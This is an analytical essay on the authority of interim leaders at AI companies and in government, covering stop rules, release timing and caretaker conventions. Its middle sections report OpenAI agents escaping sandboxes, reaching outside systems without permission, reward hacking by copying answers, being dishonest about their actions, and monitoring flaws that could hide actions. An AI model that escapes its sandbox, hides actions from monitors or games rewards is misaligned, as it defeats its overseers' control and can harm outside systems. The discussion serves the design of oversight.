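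In 2020 the researchers asked federal executives to rate the agencies they knew best, and obtained 4,555 ratings. For each agency, they then counted the months since January 2017 in which the nearest post requiring confirmation had lacked a confirmed holder. The average was 18 months out of a possible 42. Each year without a confirmed leader was associated with estimated performance 0.14 to 0.17 lower, on a scale from −1.96 to 1.41. Agencies without a confirmed leader for the whole period scored about 0.50 lower, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

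A short tenure can discourage interim leaders from starting long projects. Kathleen McGettigan, for example, was acting director of the US government's personnel office for about five months in 2021. The office had a long backlog of retirement claims, which staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and needed the help of hundreds of agencies. Although McGettigan was experienced, she had little reason to start, and her staff had little reason to put effort into a project that the next director might drop.

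Only 9.1% of the executives completed the survey, the study covers one administration, and its finding is a correlation based on respondents' opinions. The study controlled for political priorities, ideology and staff skills, but some agencies may have been hard to lead for reasons that also made their vacancies hard to fill.

The effect was largest early in a vacancy and faded later, perhaps because people began to expect the acting leader to stay. The estimated curve levels off after about three years. This is only weak reassurance, because in the earlier study *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2023), agencies with vacancies of three to four years rated their own performance about one standard deviation lower than agencies with confirmed leaders did.

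Interim leaders' short time horizon applies to AI companies better than the numbers do. An interim head of safety may well put off building a new testing system that takes a year, and such delays make later releases more dangerous, so a board can't simply tell an interim leader to defer everything difficult. The board should also ask whether the interim leader is a candidate for the permanent job, since candidates have more reason to rush a visible launch, while caretakers have more reason to neglect slow work.

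### The case for deciding now

The first argument against waiting is that an interim leader's authority is as legitimate as a permanent leader's. The same board appoints both, and it usually knows which decisions are coming when it chooses the interim leader. A chief executive in the first week of a permanent contract has no obviously better claim to approve a release than one in the third month of an interim contract. Voters or a senate may give a government leader special standing, but an ordinary company has no such process.

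Staff may still see an interim leader as less legitimate than a permanent one. The Center for Presidential Transition (2024), which advises incoming American administrations, notes that acting officials can be seen as having less authority than those confirmed by the Senate. A rule that interim leaders must always leave hard-to-reverse decisions to the permanent leader would make this worse, because employees would learn to take every serious question to someone else.

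The interim leader may also be the better judge. An insider who has followed a model through training knows which test results worried the team, while an outside successor has to learn this from summaries. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell concludes that stand-ins in government generally hurt performance and accountability, but sometimes bring expertise their agencies need. Esade says that senior managers can be more likely to leave during interim periods, so the company may have lost people who understood the model by the time a successor arrives.

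A company also can't count on getting a good successor. *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs? (2026)* finds that chief executives who follow an interim leader are considerably less likely than others to leave early because of poor performance, apparently because directors fear harming the company further. If an interim leader leaves a dangerous decision to a successor, that person may handle it badly and still keep the job.

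Vacancies can also last a long time. The interim terms that Chen and colleagues studied averaged nine months, and the longest lasted 33 months. Long gaps are normal in government, where 30% or more of the leadership jobs in Cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee at any given time, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). An AI company that waited through a long vacancy for a permanent leader might skip an entire generation of its own models.

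Finally, if the interim leader does nothing, a release may go ahead before the permanent leader can decide on it. Companies schedule releases months ahead, and a scheduled release can proceed without a further decision. Suppose engineers have programmed a download page for a model's weights to open on Monday, and an interim chief executive who takes over on Friday resolves to leave large matters to the successor. The weights will become public on Monday without the interim leader's approval, even though the interim leader had three days to prevent it.

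A temporary block on a dangerous use may expire on a set date, or a contract may oblige the company to deliver a model unless it objects in time. Both will happen unless somebody acts to stop them. An interim leader should therefore ask on the first day what will happen automatically during the next few weeks, and postpone any hard-to-reverse item that nobody with authority has reviewed. Postponing a release is easier than halting a model already in use, because no customer depends on it yet.

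These arguments are strong against waiting for a particular person but much weaker against waiting for a review, which the company can finish while the post is vacant. In the invented example, the gain from 20 to 67 came from the tests, which would have found the same faults whoever was chief executive. If the board can approve the release once the tests are complete, it doesn't need to wait for the permanent leader.

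### What a delay costs

Competition is the usual reason for refusing even a short review. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how long models lead its index of language-model ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as partly a sign of much fiercer competition.

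At that pace, five or six models would take the lead during a nine-month interim term. A company competing for first place would fall badly behind if it froze its releases for that long.

But the figure overstates the pressure from competitors. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts cases where a company's new model overtakes its own older one. Its dates show that OpenAI's own newer models ended at least three of the six longest leads. For example, GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.48 to GPT-5's 150.00. Most companies never lead the index, and for them a few weeks may matter less than a customer's deadline.

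The seven-week figure still allows a rough estimate of the value lost to a delay. If 30 of the model's 100 points of value come from being ahead, and a competitor will overtake it in seven weeks whether the company releases it today or later, each week of delay loses about 4.3 points. The loss of 10 points in the original example corresponds to a little over two weeks, which is enough time for a focused review but not for most searches for a chief executive.

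With open weights, waiting is better even if the company loses its whole lead. A harmless model would then be worth 70, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 70 − 14 = 49, compared with 20 for publishing at once. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the model's value falls below about 38, which could happen over nine months because an outdated model attracts few users. If the value dropped to 30, waiting would be worth only 13.

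Hosted access leaves far less time to wait. A delay is worthwhile only if the model keeps about 94 of its 100 points, which at this rate allows roughly ten days. An interim leader who sends every hosted update to the board for a month is probably wasting the company's time.

These numbers depend on their assumptions, and a real company would have to estimate its own. They do suggest that anyone who argues a release can't wait should be asked whether that applies to the weights as well as to hosted access. A competitor's launch next week may justify hosted access now, but it is rarely a reason to release the weights the same day. The company can earn most of the early revenue from the hosted version while the reviewers finish, and the interim leader can set them a deadline so that the review doesn't drag on until the successor arrives.

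## Stopping work or withholding a release without the board

On the conditional view, an interim leader can tighten safety measures alone because a successor can lift a pause. OpenAI's record in 2026 is a good test of whether pauses can be lifted, because the company stopped training more than once that year and dropped a model shortly before its planned release. It is much less useful for judging interim leaders. OpenAI had several people in temporary posts at the time, but no public account shows that any of them made these decisions.

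### OpenAI's temporary posts in 2026

Fidji Simo expected to be on sick leave for several weeks from April. Greg Brockman took over product, including the plans for a "super app", while Jason Kwon, Sarah Friar and Denise Dresser covered the business side, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, also stepped down for health reasons, and Gary Briggs temporarily replaced her.

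Four people therefore shared the work of one absent executive, and the public accounts don't show which of them, if any, could hold back a launch. A company that divides a post among several people should name who takes over the power to stop work or withhold a release. Otherwise each of them can reasonably assume that another has it.

In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Mia Glaese, according to PYMNTS. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that Heidecke's role would go to an executive in charge of both research and safety teams, presumably Glaese. An interim head of safety in that position reports to someone who is also responsible for the progress of research, so she needs the power to stop work without that person's agreement.

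### Who dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

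Jain explained the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* summarises in Greek. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests of whether a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

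It isn't clear whether Jain was still an interim leader by then. Ray calls her "OpenAI's head of safety systems", and the other reports use similar titles, but journalists often leave out the word "interim". None of the reports mentions a permanent appointment.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Reporter.gr attributes it to the company and quotes Jain only on the reasons. OpenAI's formal rules give the final say on a release to the chief executive or someone he designates, so Sam Altman probably made or accepted the decision, but the reports don't name him either. The case therefore doesn't prove that an interim head of safety can stop a flagship launch.

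The decision left OpenAI with most of its options. The company gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, but withholding a model doesn't destroy it. OpenAI could still do more training on the base model (the version before later training shapes its behaviour). Customers had to wait for a model that was better at finishing demanding work without help, but none depended on it yet, so this is the easiest kind of stop to entrust to an interim leader.

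The case also shows that an interim leader who inherits an approved model shouldn't assume that the approval extends to an update of it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The company had tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Four weeks after publication, OpenAI dropped Astra's next version because it did worse than Astra.

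### How long it took to restart

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training and research. A second incident on 20 September led to a wider pause. Permanent leaders were in charge throughout. Altman was chief executive, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke for the company about the August measures, according to Fortune (2026). The dates below therefore show how reversible a stop is, but not how an interim leader would use the power to order one.

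Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Case by case over several weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Between the July incident and 18 August | After two weeks |
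| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Before 1 September | After 1 September, date not published |
| The training run in the September incident | 20 September | Never |
| All other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Between 20 and 25 September | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* give the summer dates. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the autumn pause as 11 days. That count appears to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. The company decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

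OpenAI could lift the pauses in days or weeks and needed no outsider's permission, which supports the conditional view. But restarting took much longer than stopping. OpenAI halted the research runs immediately, then had to examine each kind of work separately and move much of it to more secure systems. On 18 August many of the runs involving Astra were still waiting to be moved. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An interim leader who orders a broad pause on the last day of the job may leave the successor several weeks of work to restart everything.

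OpenAI also never restarted the run at the centre of the September incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company planned to begin a new one with extra safety measures. OpenAI chose this freely and could presumably have continued from the stored weights. But a stop can easily become a cancellation, so whoever stops a run should record who has the authority to abandon it.

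The autumn pause did produce useful information. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents succeeded by using software flaws nobody had known about. The company fixed the flaws before restarting.

Lifting a pause counts as loosening, even if it only restores the old position, because it permits more than the pause did. OpenAI judged for itself when its systems were ready. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

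An interim leader who can stop a system alone should need a second person's approval to restart it. If the alert that prompted the stop was plainly false, a colleague on the same shift can approve the restart within minutes. If something really went wrong, the directors should approve it.

### The stop that took two and a half hours

By 18 August, OpenAI had adopted a rule for urgent stops. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

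On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The agent sent the chatbot at least 20 questions, including "What is the capital of France". The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began investigating three minutes later.

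The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which relays OpenAI's own report, the run was stopped manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was nearly two hours and 50 minutes after the agent first contacted the chatbot. If the August rule applied to this alert, the teams missed their deadline by about two hours.

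The agent's questions were harmless, but two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a reviewer could not have assumed so. Detection worked reasonably well. Most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, when the company's written rule already required staff to stop if in doubt.

OpenAI has not explained the confusion in detail. It may have arisen because the August rule gives the duty to three teams and names no individual, so everyone can wait for someone else. It may also have arisen because staff who expect an automatic stop think the matter isn't serious when none occurs. OpenAI also found that reviewers had misread some alerts. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, they assumed its attempt to get out had failed, although it had sent requests to outside services.

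An interim leader would probably be even slower to act. Someone in their second week may not know whether stopping an expensive run is part of the job, and will want to ask first. Clear written authority to stop a run therefore helps an interim leader more than a permanent one, who can rely on experience and the chief executive's trust.

### An emergency rule

A board can settle the matter in advance with a short rule, which would apply equally to interim and permanent leaders:

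1. The duty roster names one person for every hour of the day who can stop a system without asking anyone. Every leader above that person has the same power.
2. This person must stop the system if there are signs that it has crossed a security boundary, has tried to, or is causing serious harm, and nobody can rule them out within 30 minutes.
3. The power covers pausing a training run, restricting or withdrawing hosted access, and postponing a release. It doesn't cover deleting weights or records, dismissing staff or changing the safety framework.
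4. Within an hour, the person who ordered the stop tells the director named in the mandate and writes down what they saw and what they stopped.
5. The power ends after 72 hours. Whether to continue the stop is then a decision for the board or its standing committee, and the system stays off until they decide.

The second point copies the best feature of OpenAI's rule, which is that doubt leads to a stop. This makes sense when stopping does little harm. Suppose a breach would do 200 times as much harm as a day's pause in training. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.5%. At that threshold most stops will be false alarms, and the board should tell staff to expect this, or they will stop using the power after a couple of false alarms.

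The rule would be too slow if it required proof of harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their usual tools weren't working. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. These signs look more alarming in hindsight, and at the time they could have passed for ordinary cheating. Under the rule above, crossing the boundary would have been enough to pause that run, even if nobody yet knew what it meant.

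Staff also need to be able to stop a system when no alert has sounded. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Fortune cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. Pachocki said that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise it. METR and Redwood Research nevertheless found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An engineer's observation of something strange should count as evidence even if the monitor shows nothing.

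The one-hour notice is for the directors, but outsiders may need to know too. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days later, according to Mediafax. The written note should therefore list any outside organisation whose systems may be affected, so that a change of leader doesn't further delay the warning.

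The last point of the rule is the most debatable. If the stop lapsed after 72 hours, a dangerous model could come back on because two directors were travelling. If the interim leader's power never lapsed, a pause could last until the successor arrived without anyone else agreeing to it. Ending the power while leaving the system off avoids both problems, though it gives the directors a reason to answer quickly if the stopped system earns money.

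Legislation may eventually settle some of this. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

### How the rule for nuclear plants compares

American nuclear plants have had an emergency rule of this kind for decades. A plant's licence sets detailed technical limits, and breaking them is normally a violation. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), makes an exception for emergencies. The plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and if no obvious action within the licence would protect the public equally well.

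Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before it happens. This operator directs work in the control room during a shift and does not need permission from the plant's management or the regulator. A separate rule requires the company to notify the regulator as soon as practical, and always within one hour.

The power depends on being qualified and on duty. A senior operator covering for a sick colleague has the same authority as that colleague, which suggests that an interim leader at an AI company should have the same authority in an emergency as a permanent one. But a senior operator has passed the regulator's examination and trains regularly on a simulator. No comparable licence exists for a head of AI safety, so the board has to check for itself that the people on the roster know how to stop a system and have practised doing it.

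The nuclear rule is also broader than the one proposed here, because it covers any protective action, not only a shutdown. An AI company might want something similar. Suppose users have found a way to make a hosted model help with cyberattacks, and the only available filter hasn't had the two weeks of testing that the safety framework requires. Installing it immediately would mean breaking the framework to protect people.

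But an AI company would rarely meet the condition that no permitted action is good enough, because it can usually withdraw the model or go back to the previous version without breaking any safety rule. A reactor is harder to make safe, since its fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown. An interim leader should therefore have the power to stop a system but should ask a director before breaking a safety rule, even for a good reason.

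### When stopping does lasting harm

Stopping a service can also hurt people, and some of the harm will remain after the service returns. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence on this point because they mainly affected the company's own research, whereas withdrawing a hosted model affects outsiders. If a hospital is using the model to repair its computer systems during an attack, a six-hour interruption could let the attackers in, and switching the model back on would not reverse that.

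In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges a milder version of the problem: its safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. ChatGPT may prompt users to review a paused action before continuing, but for API customers the task stops, possibly halfway through.

A blanket pause can also interrupt safety work, because researchers need to run a model to study why it misbehaves. OpenAI dealt with this by moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

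The objection is a good reason to require more evidence when stopping would cause greater losses. In the invented example, a 0.5% chance of a breach justified a pause. If withdrawing a widely used service would cause 40 times the loss of that pause, the chance has to be above 20%. The person on duty can't calculate this in the middle of the night, so the board should sort the company's systems beforehand into those that staff should stop whenever in doubt and those they should stop only on stronger evidence.

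It is also a good reason to choose the narrowest measure that removes the danger. Within days of a stop, a company may find a limited way to continue, as OpenAI did when it restored a more restricted path for running code. For a hosted model, the interim leader might switch off its access to outside tools, block the accounts that are misusing it, or move everyone to the previous version, since a hospital is much better off with an older model than with none. Staff should test these measures in advance and keep a list of customers to telephone before switching anything off.

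The objection doesn't justify making interim leaders wait for the board. Wrongly stopping a service for six hours may do serious harm, but so may spending those six hours looking for a director while the model attacks someone's systems. A permanent leader would face the same choice with the same information. The length of the appointment matters only later, when there is time to ask someone.

### How an emergency power turns into policy

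In the September incident, OpenAI first stopped the affected run, and within five days it decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Stopping the run was an emergency decision, but the wider pause was a much larger one that the company had days to consider. If an interim leader had been in charge, the emergency rule should have covered stopping the run, but the wider pause should have gone to the directors, who would have had time to meet.

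The conditions for ending a pause can also turn it into policy. In September, OpenAI's condition was to confirm that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and to test the system further. Staff could meet that condition by fixing what had gone wrong. After the July incident, the company had set more general requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 18 August it announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together.

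Those requirements may well be sensible, and permanent leaders adopted them openly. But an interim head of safety who said that training would resume once the company had stronger evidence of good behaviour would be setting a new safety standard without following the procedure for one. Such a standard could also be expensive, as OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. An interim leader's conditions for a restart should therefore concern the fault that caused the stop. Any more general condition is a proposal to change the safety framework and needs the usual approval.

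Repeated stops are harder to control. If a new 72-hour stop can begin whenever the last one ends, ten in a row add up to a month's pause that no director has approved. The rule should allow a second stop only on new evidence. Directors can help by asking for a monthly list of all stops, which would also show whether one team is using the power far more than others.

The power also should not last "until the permanent leader returns". Simo never returned, so an emergency measure tied to her return would have had no end date.

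The emergency can also become an excuse for loosening a rule. An interim leader might argue that hospitals under attack need a new model immediately, and release it without the required tests. Even if the leader is sincere and the model may help, attackers could use it too, and the company can usually give a few defenders supervised access while it completes the tests.

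## Rules governments apply to acting officials and caretaker ministers

Governments often have temporary decision-makers, and some have written rules for them. Australia and New Zealand limit what ministers decide while it is unclear who will govern next. The United States mainly limits who may fill a vacant senior post and for how long, and gives a properly chosen acting official the post's full powers.

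### What a caretaker government puts off

In Australia, the caretaker period begins when the House of Representatives dissolves for an election. It ends when the result is clear or, if the government changes, when the new government takes office. *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives two reasons for restraint during this period. Without a House, nobody can hold ministers to account in the normal way, and any election may bring in a different government.

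Ordinary administration continues, but ministers avoid significant appointments, major contracts and major policy decisions that would commit the next government. Whether a policy decision is "major" depends on its cost, its importance and whether the parties are arguing about it in the campaign. The convention therefore doesn't cover a decision that looks small and uncontroversial, even if nobody can undo it. That gap would matter at an AI company, where the release of a minor open-weight model could easily look small and uncontroversial.

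When a decision can't wait, the guidance favours stopgaps. A minister can fill an essential post with an acting or short-term appointment. An agency can sign a necessary contract with a clause that lets the next government end it. In international negotiations, the government can attend as an observer or tell the other countries that its successor will have to authorise any result.

If a major decision is unavoidable, a caretaker minister usually consults the Opposition's spokesperson first. They explain why the decision can't wait, discuss alternatives and allow time for a reply, but don't need the Opposition's agreement. Past governments have consulted the Opposition in this way before sending urgent aid to drought-affected areas.

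Government advertising follows a stricter rule. All campaigns except the electoral commission's stop on the first day of the caretaker period, officials review them one by one, and the government seeks bipartisan agreement before restarting any. Military recruitment and public health campaigns usually resume. An interim leader who inherits a calendar of scheduled releases could do the same with the irreversible ones, since pausing them all takes less time than working out which are safe.

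New Zealand's Cabinet Manual, which DPMC, the prime minister's department there, publishes, sets out a clearer order of steps. Its convention applies after an election until a new administration takes office, and also when a government has clearly lost the confidence of the House. If nobody yet knows who will govern next, ministers handle significant decisions as follows:

1. They defer the decision if they can.
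2. If they can't, they make a temporary arrangement, such as extending a contract for a short period.
3. If that is impossible too, they consult the other parties to establish whether a majority of the House supports the proposed action.

A caretaker government follows the same steps in an emergency, though a flood or an earthquake usually rules out the first step immediately. If the next government is known but hasn't taken office, the outgoing one starts no new policies. On anything too important to delay, it follows the incoming government's advice even if it disagrees.

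Both countries' rules also cover decisions that ministers made before the caretaker period. Under the Australian conventions, a government can still announce such a decision. In New Zealand, ministers can usually carry it out as well, but the manual suggests that they may need to consult other parties first if it would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

Stability AI was in a similar position in June 2024. It had promised an open release of Stable Diffusion 3 before its interim leaders took over, so publishing the weights could look like carrying out an earlier decision. Under New Zealand's approach, that promise would not have been enough, and the interim leaders would have considered consulting someone else before publishing.

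### Why ministers follow rules that are not law

In Australia and New Zealand, the people whom the caretaker conventions restrain also interpret them. PM&C describes the Australian conventions as "not legally binding, nor hard and fast rules", and agency heads, the prime minister and ministers are responsible for observing them. In New Zealand, a caretaker government keeps its full lawful authority, and the prime minister has the final say on how the convention applies.

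The caretaker convention seems to work. During New Zealand's 2023 coalition talks, the constitutional scholar Andrew Geddis said it appeared to be operating as expected, according to The Spinoff's *this is what your government is not doing*. One expert's remark is weak evidence, but successive Australian governments have also accepted the conventions. Governments probably comply because every large party expects to be in opposition some day and wants its opponents to show the same restraint. Rivals and journalists would also notice a breach.

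An interim chief executive has much weaker reasons to comply. He or she may never be in the successor's position, and outsiders rarely see how a company decides on a release. A board that wants this kind of restraint should write it into the interim leader's mandate, which the board can enforce by dismissal.

Both countries already ask state-owned businesses to follow their caretaker conventions as far as the businesses' legal obligations allow. Company directors can evidently work under such rules, although they apply because of a change of government, not because the company's top job is vacant.

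### Who may act under the US Vacancies Act

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 covers executive agency posts that the president fills with the Senate's consent. The "first assistant", usually the top deputy, takes over automatically (Congressional Research Service, *The Vacancies Act*, 2026). The president can instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

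A person the president nominates for a permanent job usually can't also serve in it as an acting official, unless they were already an established first assistant. Company boards have no such rule, although the accounting research on interim chief executives suggests that candidates for the permanent job use their discretion to make themselves look good. A strict ban on candidates serving as interim leaders would often exclude the best-informed insider. A board could instead let a candidate run the company but have a director make the final decision on any open-weight release.

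An acting official can generally serve for 210 days. The period runs from the start of the vacancy, so replacing one acting official with another doesn't restart it. If a new president takes office during the vacancy, the period is effectively 300 days. *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, from the congressional audit office (GAO), indicates that the limits don't apply when sickness caused the vacancy.

Nominations can extend the limit considerably. If the president nominates someone on day 200 and the Senate returns the nomination 150 days later, the acting official can then serve for another 210 days, until day 560. If the president makes a second nomination on day 550 and the Senate also returns it after 150 days, acting service can last until day 910, about two and a half years after the vacancy began.

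If someone serves in breach of these rules, any action they take in performing a "function or duty" of the office has "no force or effect" and "may not be ratified", according to the statute's text on GovInfo. In practice, someone harmed by the action usually has to sue to have this penalty enforced. The penalty doesn't cover certain posts, including Senate-confirmed inspectors general and chief financial officers.

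Under the Act, a "function or duty" is one that a statute or regulation requires a particular officer, and only that officer, to perform. Some courts have read this to mean only duties that the officer can't delegate. One appeal court admitted that this reading makes the Act's scope "vanishingly small", because officials can delegate most of what they do. Other judges include any duty that the law assigns to a single post. The dispute matters because an agency can keep someone in charge after the time limit by delegating the office's work to them under a different title. In 2025 another appeal court rejected a delegation so complete that it was indistinguishable from acting service.

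A validly serving acting official normally has all the powers of the post, with occasional exceptions. In 2020, for example, a court held that an acting secretary of homeland security could not change the order of succession to that office. But the Act has no general rule against major or irreversible decisions, so an acting official who meets its conditions can rewrite an agency's policy in the first week.

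### An acting official's asylum rules

Lee Francis Cissna, the director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, resigned on 1 June 2019, and his deputy, Mark Koumans, automatically became acting director. Nine days later the acting secretary of homeland security, Kevin McAleenan, gave the new post of principal deputy director to Kenneth Cuccinelli, who had never worked for the federal government. McAleenan also designated the new post as "first assistant" to the director, the position whose holder becomes acting director by default. Cuccinelli therefore replaced Koumans on his first day. Both changes would lapse when the president appointed a permanent director.

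Within weeks, Cuccinelli changed the preparation for credible-fear interviews. In these interviews, officials decide whether people facing rapid deportation have a strong enough fear of persecution for the government to consider their asylum claims further. Five asylum seekers and a legal aid group sued.

| What changed | Before | After | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to consult a lawyer or anyone else before the interview | 72 hours at family detention centres, 48 hours elsewhere | One full calendar day | Set aside |
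| Requests for more time | Officers could grant them | Refused except in extraordinary circumstances | Set aside |
| Legal orientation in person at a detention centre in Dilley, Texas | Officials explained the process and answered questions | Cancelled, according to the plaintiffs | No jurisdiction |

In *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Cuccinelli was not lawfully the acting director of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services. Moss reasoned that a first assistant must be subordinate to someone at some point. Cuccinelli had been in charge from the start, and his post would lose its first assistant status as soon as a director was appointed. Moss did not decide whether someone who becomes first assistant after a vacancy begins can ever serve in an acting role. According to the Congressional Research Service,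 several courts have since ruled that such a person cannot.

The judge then had to decide whether the Act's penalty applied to the two written directives. Federal law gives only the director the job of setting the agency's policies, and the department had not reassigned that job before the vacancy. The judge therefore held that the directives had no force. As a second ground, he relied on general administrative law, under which a court asks whether an error could have affected the result. He could not be confident that another acting director would have issued the same directives.

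The judge did not decide whether the directives were otherwise lawful. If Koumans had signed the same memorandum as acting director, the challenge to Cuccinelli's appointment would have failed, and the plaintiffs would have had to rely on their other arguments. The department could easily have avoided the problem. A congressional committee had questioned Cuccinelli's appointment on 18 June, two weeks before he signed the memorandum.

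The ruling reversed only some of the directives' effects. The directives had applied for almost eight months, since July 2019. The judge cancelled the failed interviews and removal orders of the five people who had sued, but he had no jurisdiction over other asylum seekers' cases.

He also could not review the cancellation of the orientation. Immigration Impact, an advocacy blog, attributes this to a rule that let him review only written policies, and the agency had never put the cancellation in writing. An unwritten change can escape review at a company too. If an acting head of safety tells testers in a meeting to skip a step, the successor may never learn about the change.

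By mid-April 2020, the agency had neither reissued nor ratified the two directives. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said doing either would create a new claim. The government appealed against the March ruling but withdrew the appeal that August, and the district court dismissed the remaining claims as moot a year later, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli*. The appeal court therefore never decided whether Moss was right.

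### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Three people led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) between April and July 2026. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.

Collin Burns left after less than a week. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head of CAISI, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

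Bennet also reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. But his title was just "director", so an AI company negotiating a testing agreement with him might reasonably have assumed he would stay to carry it out.

The Vacancies Act probably doesn't cover the post. It applies only to jobs that require Senate confirmation, and Fall took over about a week after the reports of Burns's removal, which would be unusually fast for a Senate vote. A member of Congress was also still calling for a law to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. If the Act doesn't apply, neither do its 210-day limit and penalty, and any limits on an acting head have to come from the department.

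The press reports on the three heads are about personnel and do not establish whether testing agreements or methods changed under any of them. Outsiders would have trouble finding out. NDTV reports that CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models but has revealed little about how it evaluates models. If an acting head replaced a demanding test with an easier one, a developer comparing its results from April and August might wrongly conclude that its new model was safer.

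Under an executive order, developers submit new models to CAISI for voluntary review rather than mandatory tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An acting head therefore can't block a release through that review, but a mistaken favourable assessment could still do lasting harm if a company relied on it when deciding to publish a model's weights.

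Raman's appointment also removed a layer of review, because he already oversaw CAISI as head of NIST. He now both made and approved any decision that its director would normally have sent to him for approval. A company loses the same layer of review when its chief executive covers for an absent head of safety. Raman did have less reason than many interim leaders to use the post to impress whoever was choosing the permanent director, because he was reportedly assessing candidates for the job.

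### How far the comparison with companies holds

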